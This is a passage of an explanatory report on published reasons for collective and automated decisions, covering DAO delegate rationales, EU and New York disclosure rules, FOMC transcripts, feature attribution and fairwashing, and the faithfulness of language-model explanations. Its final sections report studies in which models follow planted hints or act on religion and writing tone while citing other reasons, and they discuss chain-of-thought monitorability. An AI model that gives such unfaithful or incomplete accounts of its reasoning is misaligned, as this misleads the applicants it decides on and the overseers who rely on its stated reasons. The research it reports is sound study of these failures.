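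A large delegate lost little money by not explaining its votes. In August, Camelot voted on all three proposals, explained none of its votes and received $1,350 of a possible $1,500. Six other delegates also voted on all three and gave no reasons. Of the 30 rationales counted as missing that month, five had been written but were late.

So the most visible problem in 2026 was missing text rather than too much of it. paulofonseca may still be right about AI, because the monthly counts only cover whether a delegate posted in time, not who wrote the post. But delegates had little need for AI under the rule, since one sentence about liking the proposal earned the same money as 400 words from a chatbot.

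One advantage of the rule was that anyone could check compliance. Curia needed only two timestamps to catch the late payment. Some delegates had also posted a placeholder and filled in their reasons weeks later. The July results in *Rewarding Active Delegates* (2026) show how the manager closed that gap. It used the forum's edit history to find when the actual rationale first appeared, and counted exactly 120 hours from the end of the vote. According to OpCo's *RAD Bi-annual Transparency Report* (2026), by May the manager was charging $600 per proposal, far less than the two salaries that quality scoring had required. That is a reasonable price for confirming that delegates posted something, but the checks don't show whether delegates meant what they wrote.

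Published reasons have also been useful at Arbitrum. After DIP 2.0 failed, its proposers used delegates' feedback from the vote to turn it into RAD. They dropped an unpopular system in which existing members vouched for new ones, separated payments for delegates from those for other contributors, and set the budget in dollars. They could not have learned to make those changes from the vote tally alone. Another delegate said he relied on rationales to judge how sound other delegates' votes were. But if paulofonseca is right that good delegates explain themselves anyway, the DAO might have had much of this benefit without paying for every rationale.

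### An AI voter loses its votes

RAD excluded AI agents, but Arbitrum had already dealt with some as voters. Event Horizon is a pool whose participants vote on how to use voting power that others have delegated to it. When chvax.eth put the September 2024 incentive proposal to the pool, participants cast 9 votes for version 1.5 and 8 abstentions. Event Horizon later began using AI agents, and in 2025 the DAO cut the voting power it delegated to the pool from 7 million ARB to 100,000.

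A delegate might have voted for the cut because the agents' rationales were poor, because they disliked how the pool had voted, or because the DAO had agreed to lend its tokens to one kind of pool and now had another. Someone who objected to the change of mandate would have voted for the cut even if every rationale had been excellent. The size of the cut therefore does not establish that the community read the AI's reasons and rejected them.

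The episode shows that a DAO can take power back from an AI voter, a remedy that most recipients of automated decisions lack. Crediting published rationales with that result would require evidence that delegates relied on them.

### Reasons by the hundred million

The EU has by far the largest collection of compulsory reasons. The Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for removing or restricting their content. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each statement gives the legal or contractual ground for the decision and indicates whether the platform used automation.

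Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the platforms' grounds for decisions, restrictions, speed and use of automation, then checked the entries against the platforms' own transparency reports. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure. A notable share of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies.

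*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency, but also that the database's design left platforms a great deal of discretion over how much they disclosed.

Unlike Arbitrum's delegates, these platforms did submit reasons, in enormous quantities, but the reasons explained little. A platform that handles millions of posts has a strong incentive to submit a standard ground for each decision. The user may learn which rule the platform invoked, but not why it thought the post broke that rule. Outside researchers can check even less, because the database does not contain the post. Even if the entries were perfectly consistent, they would not show whether any particular reason was true.

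Still, the database made the inconsistencies visible. Trujillo and colleagues could compare eight companies because all of them had to use the same fields, and the researchers could check the figures against a second set. That would be much harder with free-text rationales scattered across forum threads. A grant fund that publishes its scores in one table gives its members a similar advantage, even if the sentence beside each score is boilerplate.

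### Audit results that employers did not publish

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish evidence about an automated hiring tool, but does not require them to give applicants the reasons for a decision. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

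The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The ratio can reveal a pattern that no individual rationale would, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from it what lowered her score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with nothing on its website is breaking the law, has concluded that its tool is exempt, or does not use one.

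Employers published few audits, and nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb minimum in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employers' discretion could also explain these results, since a company with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, suggests that the city made little effort to find violations. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, which misdirected 75% of them.

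Complaints are a poor way to detect missing disclosures because most applicants do not know that an employer used a tool, so they cannot tell that a notice is missing. Arbitrum avoided this problem because OpCo had a list of enrolled delegates and a public record of their votes, which let it count every missing rationale. A cooperative could do the same if it required a statement with every decision, even to confirm that no AI system took part, because any missing statement would then be a breach.

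### Debate with an audience

Arbitrum, the EU and New York all asked for a document. The US Federal Reserve instead published the discussions of its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied how this affected the discussions. Staff had long taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members did not know that transcripts of the tapes still existed. This came out in 1993, under pressure from Congress, and the committee agreed to publish its transcripts with a five-year delay.

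That accident produced an unusually good natural experiment, because researchers could compare what members said when they thought nobody outside would ever see it with what they said once they knew that everyone would. Hansen and colleagues used the transcripts from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman, from 1987 to 2006. They used an algorithm to sort the committee's language into 40 topics according to which words tended to occur together, then measured how wide a range of topics each member discussed and how closely members followed one another.

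Other things changed in the 1990s besides the publication of transcripts, so comparing the periods before and after would not show whether publication caused the change. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more of a reputation still to make and should react more strongly to being on the record, so if publication was the cause, the change should be larger among them.

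Hansen and colleagues found two opposing effects. Members seemed to prepare more carefully, and their discussion of the economy became more quantitative, an effect they call discipline. But the meetings also became more scripted and less interactive, and newer members engaged less in the back-and-forth over policy, which they call conformity. They also measured influence by whose topics other members later took up, and found that newer members' contributions became more influential after 1993. They therefore think the gain from discipline probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

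This is the best evidence in any of these cases that compulsory reasons had a benefit, but it concerns the quality of preparation. It does not show that members explained their votes more honestly in the published words. Some of the lost back-and-forth may have been members thinking aloud, admitting doubt or changing their minds, which would have helped readers understand the decision. The members also had careers to protect, so the finding does not transfer directly to an AI system.

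If a grant committee knows that the organization's members will read its discussion of the AI's scores, it may prepare better but be less willing to admit that nobody understands why the AI gave a proposal a 4 for feasibility. Arbitrum's deadline largely avoids this problem because delegates can wait until the vote is over to publish their reasons. But by then they also know who won and can tailor their reasons to the result.

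## What does a list of factors establish?

If a grant fund publishes its criteria, weights and scores, its members can recompute its decisions. But other rules may lead to the same decisions, so a list of factors can pass this check and still leave out the factor that mattered.

### Two rules, same decisions

Suppose the community fund publishes its decisions on two projects. Project A scores 8 for need, 6 for feasibility and 5 for reach, and project B scores 4, 7 and 6. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so A's total is 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 6.8 and B's is 2.0 + 2.1 + 1.2 = 5.3. The pass mark is 6.0, so the fund pays for A and refuses B.

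But A's application happens to be long, and B's is short. If the fund were secretly following the rule "fund long applications", it would have made the same two decisions. A member who recomputes both totals will find no mistake, whichever rule the fund used.

If the language model tends to give long applications higher scores, length affects the outcome even when nobody intends it to and the scores are added up correctly.

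Project C, a short application with scores of 9, 6 and 5, separates the two rules.

| Project | Scores | Total | Length | Published rule | "Fund long applications" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6, 5 | 6.8 | Long | Fund | Fund |
| B | 4, 7, 6 | 5.3 | Short | Refuse | Refuse |
| C | 9, 6, 5 | 7.3 | Short | Fund | Refuse |

If the fund refuses C, the published rule is wrong or incomplete. If it pays for C, members can discard the rule about length, but they still can't be sure of the published rule. Weighting the three criteria equally would give totals of 6.3, 5.7 and 6.7, and therefore the same three decisions. A rule that funds any project scoring at least 6 for need, and ignores the other criteria, would also give those decisions. The tool library scored 7 for need and was refused, which rules out a pass mark of 6, but a need-only rule with a pass mark of 7.5 fits all four decisions.

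A new decision helps identify the rule in use only if the candidate rules would give different results for it, so more projects like A and B would add nothing. The difference between the rules matters to the next applicant, who may spend a month documenting need when a longer application would have worked just as well.

The same thing happens with real models. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues used the same medical data to train a linear regression, which is a weighted sum, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but a standard method for measuring each factor's influence gave different results for them, even on a case where their predictions matched.

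*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports that, across 24 datasets, models of the same type tended to produce similar lists of important factors, while models of different types often produced different lists even when their predictions were identical. An operator's choice of model type can therefore change the list of factors without changing any decision.

### Dividing a score among its factors

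Some rationales put a number on each factor, such as "need accounts for 83% of the result". Feature attribution methods produce these numbers. Many use the Shapley value, a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants that comes from game theory.

To apply it to a decision, the analyst picks a baseline, meaning a reference case to compare the real one with. The analyst then replaces the baseline scores with the real scores one at a time and records how much the total changes at each step. The order of the steps can affect the result, so the analyst repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the general formula, which for factor *i* out of *n* factors is

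φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. v(S) is the system's output when the factors in S have their real values and the rest their baseline values. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

For the fund's weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to

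φ(j) = w(j) × (x(j) − b(j))

where w is the weight, x the real score and b the baseline score. A factor's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. The table applies this to project A with three different baselines.

| Baseline (need, feasibility, reach) | Baseline total | Need | Feasibility | Reach | A's points above baseline | Need's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 83% |
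| 7, 5, 5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 8, 5, 5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0% |

The rule, the scores and the decision are the same in every row, and every row is correct. The first row compares A with an application in the middle of the scale, and the second with one that barely passes. A fund that wanted to play down need could use the third row and truthfully report that feasibility accounts for the whole difference. An American lender can choose in much the same way which group of applicants to compare a rejected applicant with.

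*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that there may be no obviously neutral baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about tabular data, where the choice of zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline along with the attribution, and any fund that publishes percentages should do so. A fund that publishes its weights and scores can leave out the percentages, since readers can calculate them from any baseline they choose.

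In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that there are many ways to apply the Shapley value to a model, and that these give very different results. Some even assign a contribution to factors the model never uses. The paper responds to a defense people often give of the Shapley value, that it is the only method that satisfies certain reasonable conditions.

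A method can credit a factor that the model doesn't use if it fills in missing factors by guessing them from the known ones. If long applications usually have high scores for need, then knowing that an application is long raises its expected total. The method may then give length a share of the credit, although length appears nowhere in the model. A member who saw "length" on such a list would wrongly suspect the fund of following a hidden rule. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that such correlations can also change the contribution of a factor that the model simply adds in, like the fund's criteria.

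Different attribution methods therefore often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. For methods that people commonly treat as interchangeable, the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

When two methods disagree, they may be answering different questions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either is faulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same factors, then comparing their baselines and how they handle missing factors, and then measuring their approximation errors. The methods really disagree only if all of this matches. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that two methods can also agree closely and both be wrong.

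### When fixing the stated reason changes nothing

Rejected applicants usually care more about what to change than about percentages. A counterfactual shows them this directly, but a decision may have several counterfactuals. The tool library's scores of 7, 4 and 5 gave it 5.7 points. If the fund scores in whole numbers, an 8 for need would have brought the total to 6.2, a 5 for feasibility to 6.0, and a 7 for reach to 6.1. All three statements are true, and the fund can choose which one to publish. With more factors, there are many more to choose from. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 factors, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

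Any one of the library's three changes would have been enough. An applicant is worse off when the refusal is overdetermined, meaning that the application has two or more defects, each sufficient for refusal.

Suppose the fund also refuses groups that have no bank account and groups based outside the city, and a group meets both conditions for refusal. The fund gives the missing bank account as its reason. The group opens an account, applies again and is refused again. The reason for the first refusal was true and proper under the rules, and the fund did act on it.

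Removing either defect alone would not have changed the decision, so testing them one at a time makes it look as if neither mattered. The Shapley value gives each defect half the responsibility, which seems more sensible. But it would also give each defect half if the fund refused only groups that had both. The right advice would then be different, because fixing either defect would be enough, whereas the group in the example must fix both.

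*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how often language models make this error when they explain a refusal. The decisions came from seven sets of written rules, not from the models. Four sets controlled access to documents and computer systems, and three were based on US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Because the rules were exact, Arunkumar could calculate whether an explanation would help.

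Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with a single reason from each set of rules, 420 in all. Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals under various instructions, answering each prompt five times. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. An explanation passed the test, which Arunkumar calls recourse validity, if some change to the facts it cited would have turned the refusal into an approval without changing what the person was asking for.

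In one case, a family with assets above the $100,000 limit applied for public housing. They also owned a suitable home, which was a separate ground for refusal. The explanation from the model Gemma-4-12B gave only the excess assets as the reason and cited the correct regulation. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, the home would still have disqualified them.

The rules make this failure likely. In six of the seven systems, fixing any single correct reason would have left the applicant refused in 95% to 100% of the cases with two or more reasons. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact removed them all.

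How well the models did on refusals with several reasons depended heavily on their capability:

- The five frontier models gave explanations that passed in 92% to 99% of cases.
- Four mid-sized open models ranged from 44% to 97%.
- Eleven smaller open models ranged from 23% to 70%.

Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their scores from 40–77% to 89–99%. Even so, the frontier models averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Models also need the rules in their input. Without them, the strongest open model's score fell from 97% to 58%, so a group that asks a chatbot to explain another system's decision may get a wrong explanation if the chatbot doesn't have that system's rules.

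When a refusal had several reasons, checking that the explanation cited a real one was no better than chance at identifying useful explanations. The check scored 0.49 in Arunkumar's test, where 1 means it always ranks a useful explanation above a useless one and 0.5 is chance. When a refusal had only one reason, the check scored 0.93 among the smaller models, because a correct reason is then all the applicant needs.

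Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark for correctness. When Arunkumar asked them whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge scored 0.97 and the weakest 0.67. A reviewer at the fund would probably also judge explanations better by asking that question.

Telling three of the models to say exactly what the person should change made little difference, but telling models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. When Arunkumar gave three small models the complete list of reasons, calculated from the rules, they averaged 95%. A fund with written eligibility rules should therefore use ordinary software to work out which ones an applicant failed, and use a language model only to put the results into readable sentences.

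The test behind these pass rates is lenient, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if it never mentions that change. When Arunkumar asked three small models for advice and applied the changes they proposed, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval. The applications were artificial combinations of facts, so they don't show how often real applicants have several defects. Another language model picked out the facts each explanation cited, and one person checked a sample of 200.

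Still, the main result doesn't depend on these measurements, because it follows from the logic of the rules. It raises a problem for legal notices that give only the principal reasons. Arunkumar notes that, according to the guidance on Regulation B, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender could follow that advice and leave out a fifth reason that would get the applicant refused again.

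Sometimes an applicant can do nothing to avoid a refusal. In the three benefit systems, facts the applicant could not change, such as citizenship, were enough to cause between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons.

### Explanations chosen to hide a factor

So far the fund has been careless at worst, but from 2019 onwards several groups of researchers showed that an operator can use standard explanation tools to mislead people deliberately. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) started with a model that predicted people's incomes and treated men and women differently. They produced a simple, readable set of rules that matched about 91% of the model's decisions with less than half the disparity. Being male ranked second among the factors that influenced the model and last among those that influenced the rules.

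In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that made decisions based on race alone, and showed that explanations from two popular attribution methods could fail to identify race as important. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a misleading stand-in model could justify later decisions it was not made for, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice. These experiments used conventional models that work from tables of data. They show that such deception is possible, but not how common it is.

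An operator may not need such elaborate deception. Bordt and colleagues argue that an operator can arrive at a convenient explanation through ordinary choices of model, method, settings and comparison data, and that nobody could prove those choices wrong. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue.

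People involved in a collective decision can have both shared and opposing interests. A cooperative's members and managers generally want the scoring system to work, and an attribution may help them find a fault in it. But managers who chose the system may also want to defend it, and a rejected applicant has good reason to challenge it.

Bordt and colleagues also claim that complicated models have no unique true reason for a decision. This seems right about dividing credit among factors, since nothing in the fund's rule determines whether need should get 83% or 63%. But causal questions about a model can still have definite answers. For example, someone with access to the model can find out whether a shorter version of project A's application would have received lower scores by submitting one, several times if the scores vary. Bordt and colleagues similarly advise an examiner who can query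 the model to ignore the operator's explanations and test its decisions directly.

Without that access, an examiner has much less evidence. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman whose bank refuses her a loan. The bank tells her that she needs a higher income and two more years of work. Those changes would have got her the loan, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The bank claims to prefer explanations that change as few facts as possible, so by its own standard it should have cited her sex instead.

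Hinns and colleagues consider it practically impossible to catch this kind of selection from the published explanations alone. Even an auditor with the full declared procedure can miss it. In one of their tests, the first ten cases looked entirely consistent with the declared procedure, and the selection showed up in eight cases only when the check covered 100. Repeating the procedure and getting the same explanation doesn't prove much either, because the operator may have tried several procedures and declared the one it liked best.

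They therefore recommend restricting the operator's choices in advance. Before it receives any applications, the fund could commit to always reporting the change that requires the fewest extra points, with a fixed rule for ties. For the tool library, this would mean reporting one extra point for either need or feasibility, with the tie rule deciding which.

Cryptography can enforce part of such a commitment. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an operator commits to a model without revealing it, then supplies with each decision a proof that it calculated the explanation from that model by the declared method. In the paper's tests on small neural networks, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second.

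This would stop an operator from using one model to decide and a more presentable one to explain. The operator could still commit to an unhelpful method, and comparable proofs are not yet possible for large language models.

Researchers have also worked on detecting misleading explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated the deception that Slack and colleagues had demonstrated and proposed a quality measure for explanations, which always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers one known deception, and an operator could look for another. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports proofs that the risk of deception remains even when an operator's decisions are public, as long as auditors rely on explanations produced after the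 decisions and never inspect the model.

### Rules simple enough to read

An alternative is to use a rule that needs no separate explanation, such as a simple scoring rule, where the factors and weights are the whole model. Banks have long used such scorecards for lending. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, and Hinns and colleagues cite her work when they present such models as a way to avoid both opacity and manipulation.

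The fund's weighted sum has the same advantages. An applicant can recompute the total, list every change that would have raised it to the pass mark, and ignore any percentages the fund prints.

Simple rules also make some false explanations detectable. Suppose the fund told one group that a higher score for need would have won it the grant, and told another that a lower score would have. No weighted sum with fixed weights could produce both results, so either at least one explanation is false or the fund is using a different rule. A more flexible model could produce both, so comparing the two letters would not show whether either explanation was false.

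Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in settings where the parties' interests conflict. Operators can still choose criteria and weights that suit them, but they must do so publicly.

In most community decisions, applications arrive as free text. A reader can follow the rule that turned scores of 7, 4 and 5 into a refusal, but a language model produced those scores from the text, and the rule doesn't show how.

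The fund could make more of the decision readable by asking applicants questions with definite answers. It could replace the single score for feasibility with points for having premises, a budget and someone who has run a similar project. The tool library would then see exactly how many points it lost for the missing lease, and could correct the record if the fund had overlooked one. If applicants still wrote free text, a language model could find the answers and quote the passages it relied on, and a volunteer could check the quotations in a few minutes.

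A checklist would miss some of what the fund cares about. A neighbour's promise to lend a garage may be worth as much as a lease, but it wouldn't earn the points. Groups used to filling in forms would probably do better than groups with good ideas. A checklist also can't measure whether a plan makes sense. If the fund wants to assess that, a person or a model has to read the application and form an opinion, and no one can tell from the weights how they reached it.

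## Are a language model's stated reasons its actual reasons?

If asked why it gave the tool library a 4 for feasibility, the model will write a reason, usually a sensible one. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model writes this reason by the same process that produced the score, without any information about how it arrived at the score. The reason may still be right, though someone has to test it to find out.

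Faithfulness is a claim about causes, so researchers test it by changing something and observing the result. If the lack of premises caused the score of 4, attaching a lease should raise the score, and tidying up the writing alone should not.

A rationale can therefore fail by citing a factor that made no difference or by omitting one that did. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice because every statement in the rationale may be true. Much of the research tests for omissions.

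Reasoning traces can also fail in ways that a short rationale can't. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Researchers look for this by planting a hint and checking whether the trace mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing a trace, but the words don't describe that computation. Cutting or altering the trace can reveal this.
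- The wording carries information that a human reader can't see. If so, the model does worse when someone rewords the trace, even though the meaning stays the same.

No single test catches all three, so a model that does well on one may fail another.

### Planting a hint

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models followed these suggestions without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, putting hints in prompts for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026) recounts both studies in *Lie to Me* and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

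The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

For example, one hint was a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. Others were claims that the model had picked C in an earlier conversation, that the grading system would mark C correct, or that someone had obtained the answer key without authorization. In another, the answer appeared in tags that looked like the question's metadata.

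Young used 498 exam questions, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces from these cases acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models.

The model's own supposed earlier answer was the hint least often acknowledged in the traces, at only 35.5% of cases. It is also the hint that a grant fund could most easily plant by accident. If the fund's system includes last year's scores in the input, the model may stay close to them, and the rationale may omit that a group did badly this year partly because it did badly last year. The percentages themselves don't carry over to grant applications, though, because these are very different from exam questions with planted wrong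 answers.

A fund would probably publish the model's short answer but not the long trace before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had given the hinted answer, searching the traces and answers separately for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
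| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So in more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the trace mentioned. This varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in the trace in 19.6% of cases.

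Better counting is unlikely to remove the gap, because it is so large and almost entirely in one direction. The keyword search is still crude, since it misses paraphrases and includes words like "source" and "consistent" that turn up in ordinary reasoning. Short answers also have less room to mention anything.

### Decisions about people

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions much closer to the fund's. Seven models from 2025 decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students to university, and wrote out their reasoning each time. Another language model suggested factors that might matter, such as gender or tone, and set up paired tests by producing two versions of each application that differed in one of these factors.

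For each factor, the researchers counted the pairs in which the two versions got different decisions. If the factor had no effect, these differences should favour each version about equally often, so a statistically significant imbalance indicates that the factor influenced the decisions. The researchers then used a language model to check whether the reasoning for those pairs cited the factor as a reason for the decision. They called the influence unverbalized if the reasoning did so in no more than 30% of the pairs.

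In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances but different sentences about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and a loan officer who read only one of them would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

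Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

The other effects were of similar size. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, mostly by 3 to 5 points, and usually did not cite gender. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones, and usually did not cite tone. So the earlier example of a model that marks down the tool library for clumsy writing but publishes a reason about premises is realistic.

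These effects are averages, so a difference of 4 points means that tone changed the outcome, on balance, for about 4 applications in 100. A rationale that never mentions tone may be accurate for most of the rest. Some of the changed decisions were also probably due to chance, because each model answered each version only once. In those cases, the reasoning could be accurate without mentioning religion, so 12.4% may understate how often the model cites religion when it changes the decision.

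The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor. Arcuschin and colleagues used a quality check that removed 42% of the candidate factors, but they accept that some flawed pairs may have got through. They also tested the method on known biases by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The method caught 85% of these hidden biases. It never flagged a bias that the model stated openly.

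The study counts a factor as verbalized even when the model's reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it, which can make models look more open than they are. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed factors this way, for example by noting an applicant's heritage and calling it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If heritage affected the decision anyway, that statement would mislead readers more than not mentioning heritage at all.

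### Asking what would have changed the decision

The fund could ask the model which change to the application would have raised the score, make that change, and submit the result. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models this way on two simpler tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence contradicted or followed from another. Each model then tried to change its own judgement by editing the text as little as possible, and judged the edited version.

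Across models with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, the share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

In one version of the test, all ten models received an extra instruction to identify the key reasons for their judgement before editing. Their edits became smaller and more often changed passages that human readers had marked as important, but they reversed the judgement less often. A fund that added this instruction to its prompt could therefore get advice that looks better to applicants but is less likely to change the decision if they follow it.

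Anyone who can run the model can check this kind of explanation. But several different changes may each be enough to change the result, as with the tool library's three ways to reach the pass mark, so an edit that works doesn't establish what caused the original score.

### Editing the reasoning trace

If the model wrote a trace before giving the score, someone can change the trace and see whether the score changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting traces short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. A model that gives the same answer after losing the second half of its trace didn't need that half. If it also gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake that should have changed it, it probably wasn't following the written steps.

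The results varied widely between models and tasks. Šekrst (2026) reports in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* that Lanham and colleagues found reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models. Šekrst also describes later work by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, in which models relied more on their traces when a problem required more computation. Scoring a two-page grant application may require little computation, in which case the model could give the same score of 4 whatever the trace contained.

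If the fund deletes the sentence about premises and the model still gives a 4, that sentence may have had no effect on the score. It is also possible that the sentence and another problem in the trace were each enough for a 4 on their own.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the earlier steps that each new reasoning step logically needed with those that statistically influenced it. On mathematics and multi-step questions, the model tended to be less certain of answers that depended on more than their stated support. This extra dependence had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct.

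So a good decision is poor evidence that the model's stated reasons were its actual reasons. If the same pattern holds for grant scores, stated reasons will be least reliable in borderline cases, which are the ones applicants most want explained.

Few community members could run these tests, which require the original trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Even the fund may have neither. Davies and Bearman note that developers may be reluctant to release raw traces because competitors could train models on them and because the traces sometimes contain dangerous information.

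### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence on the other side in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, someone who knows that the tool library got a 4 because it had no premises should be better at guessing the score of a similar group that owns a hall.

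They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most tasks were predictions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and one was a set of moral dilemmas. The model answered one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a second case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. There were 7,000 such pairs.

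The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and A is the proportion of predictions that observers get right, measured with and without the explanation. If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, accuracy rises by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 30%.

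Every model's explanations improved predictions, by 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per hundred. They also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, since otherwise any capable writer's explanations could have helped as much.

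But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

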